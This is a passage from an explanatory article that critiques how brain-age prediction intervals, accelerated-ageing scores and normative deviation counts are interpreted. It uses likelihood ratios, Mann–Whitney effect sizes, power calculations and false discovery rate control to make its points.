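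A flag would be more useful if it predicted who will become ill. Palma and colleagues found some evidence that flagged people had worse cognitive scores on average than the rest of the sample. But the rest of the sample included nearly all the healthy volunteers, so some difference is expected. Palma and colleagues did not test whether a flag predicts dementia, but they describe this as a desirable property to study in future.

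### A score for accelerated ageing

Ernsting and colleagues give each person a score from −50 to 50, which they interpret as an individual probability of accelerated brain ageing. They find the first of the network's calibrated quantile limits that includes the person's actual age and convert its level into the score. Positive scores mean that the brain looks older than the person is. For someone aged 63 whose 90% interval starts at exactly 63, 5% of the predicted distribution is below 63, so the score should be about 45.

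This score is a percentile. If the intervals are correct, healthy people's scores are spread evenly between −50 and 50, so half of healthy people have a positive score and 5% score above 45. Converting the score into a probability of accelerated ageing would require defining accelerated ageing and estimating how common it is, just as the 38% above depended on a 10% chance of disease before the scan.

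Ernsting and colleagues support the score by reporting that patients tend to score higher than healthy controls. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every patient with every control. Dividing its test statistic by the number of pairs gives the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other.

| Comparison | p-value | Chance that the first person scores higher |
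|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and healthy | below 0.001 | 62% |
| Bipolar disorder and healthy | below 0.001 | 61% |
| Mild cognitive impairment and healthy | below 0.001 | 59% |
| Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment | 0.047 | 53% |
| Depression and healthy | 0.020 | 53% |

If the score were unrelated to diagnosis, the chance would be 50%. The difference for depression is statistically significant because the study was large, with 822 patients and 924 controls, but it gives almost no information about any one person. The patients were slightly older on average than the controls, which may have hidden part of the differences, because models tend to give older people lower brain ages relative to their actual age.

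Even a large group difference would not show that the scores are accurate probabilities. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score would give the same p-values. To check their accuracy, researchers would have to follow people with a score of, say, 40 and count how many develop a particular disease. Ernsting and colleagues say such prospective screening studies are still needed, although they also write that their approach enables the use of brain age as a risk marker in clinical practice.

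*Brain Age in Conduct Disorder* also found a clear group difference that means little for one person. The study compared 1,119 young people who had conduct disorder with 1,183 who did not, across 14 cohorts. The brain-age gap was larger in those with the disorder (p = 0.0002), but only by 0.14 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of young people without the disorder would flag 6.6% of those with it. For someone with a 10% chance of having the disorder, a flag would raise that chance to only 13%.

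### Brain age intervals in young people

Samanta and colleagues propose replacing the brain-age gap with a "brain age interval", the range of actual ages that would be normal for a given scan. Their 90% intervals for people aged 6 to 22 had a median coverage of 91% and a width of 7.36 years, nearly half the age range. If the interval is centred on the prediction, a 14-year-old falls outside it only if their scan looks like that of someone younger than about 10.3 or older than about 17.7.

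Whether a person's age fell inside the interval was only weakly associated with parental education and with the p-factor, a general measure of mental health problems. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse samples are needed.

One reason to expect weak associations is that recording only whether a person falls inside or outside the interval discards most of the information in the prediction. Suppose a condition makes brains look half a year older on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.20 years, which matches the root mean square error in this study. The share of people outside their 90% interval rises only from 10% to 10.9%, because more people fall outside on one side and fewer on the other. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 20,000 people per group. Counting only people who fall outside because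 their brains look too old would take about 1,200 per group, and comparing the average gaps between predicted and actual age about 300. The interval helps to show how unusual one person's scan is, but the gap itself is usually a better measure for comparing groups.

### Checking many measurements or many people

A clinician who checks several measurements in a healthy person will often find one outside its interval. With ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one measurement falls outside is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

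Studies of the whole brain check many regions in each person. In *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders*, Segal, Parkes and colleagues (2023) compared grey matter volume in 1,032 brain regions with the range expected for a person's age, sex and scanning site. They counted a region as extremely small if its volume was more than 2.6 standard deviations below the expected value. Each region has about a 0.5% chance of falling this low in a healthy person, so a healthy person should have about five such regions. More than 75% of people in every group, including the healthy controls, had at least one. The share was only about 5 to 12% higher in people with depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or obsessive–compulsive disorder than in controls. No single region was extremely small in more than 7% of the people with any one diagnosis.

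*Normative age-related structural brain deviations* (Volkmer, Kubera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 177 brain measurements and a less strict limit of 1.96 standard deviations. About 70% of healthy people and 86% of people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders had at least one measurement below the limit. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so finding at least one low measurement would raise a 10% chance of the disorder to 12%. The number of low measurements is more informative than whether there are any. People with these disorders had more of them, and those with more tended to have slower processing speed and poorer attention.

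Using wider intervals for each measurement, or calibrating them jointly, would limit these false alarms, as it does for repeated visits. A simpler option is to choose one measurement before looking at the scan, such as hippocampal volume when the question is about Alzheimer's disease.

Screening many people causes the same problem. If a programme scans 1,000 healthy people, about 100 will fall outside their 90% intervals. One remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged people who are no different from the healthy calibration group. Bates and colleagues prove that this can be done with conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

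The calibration set has to be large, however. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among 1,000 people, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0001, and flags everyone up to that rank. With 999 calibration people, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. That equals the limit for rank 10, so the procedure flags either nobody or at least ten people, however unusual any one person's scan is.
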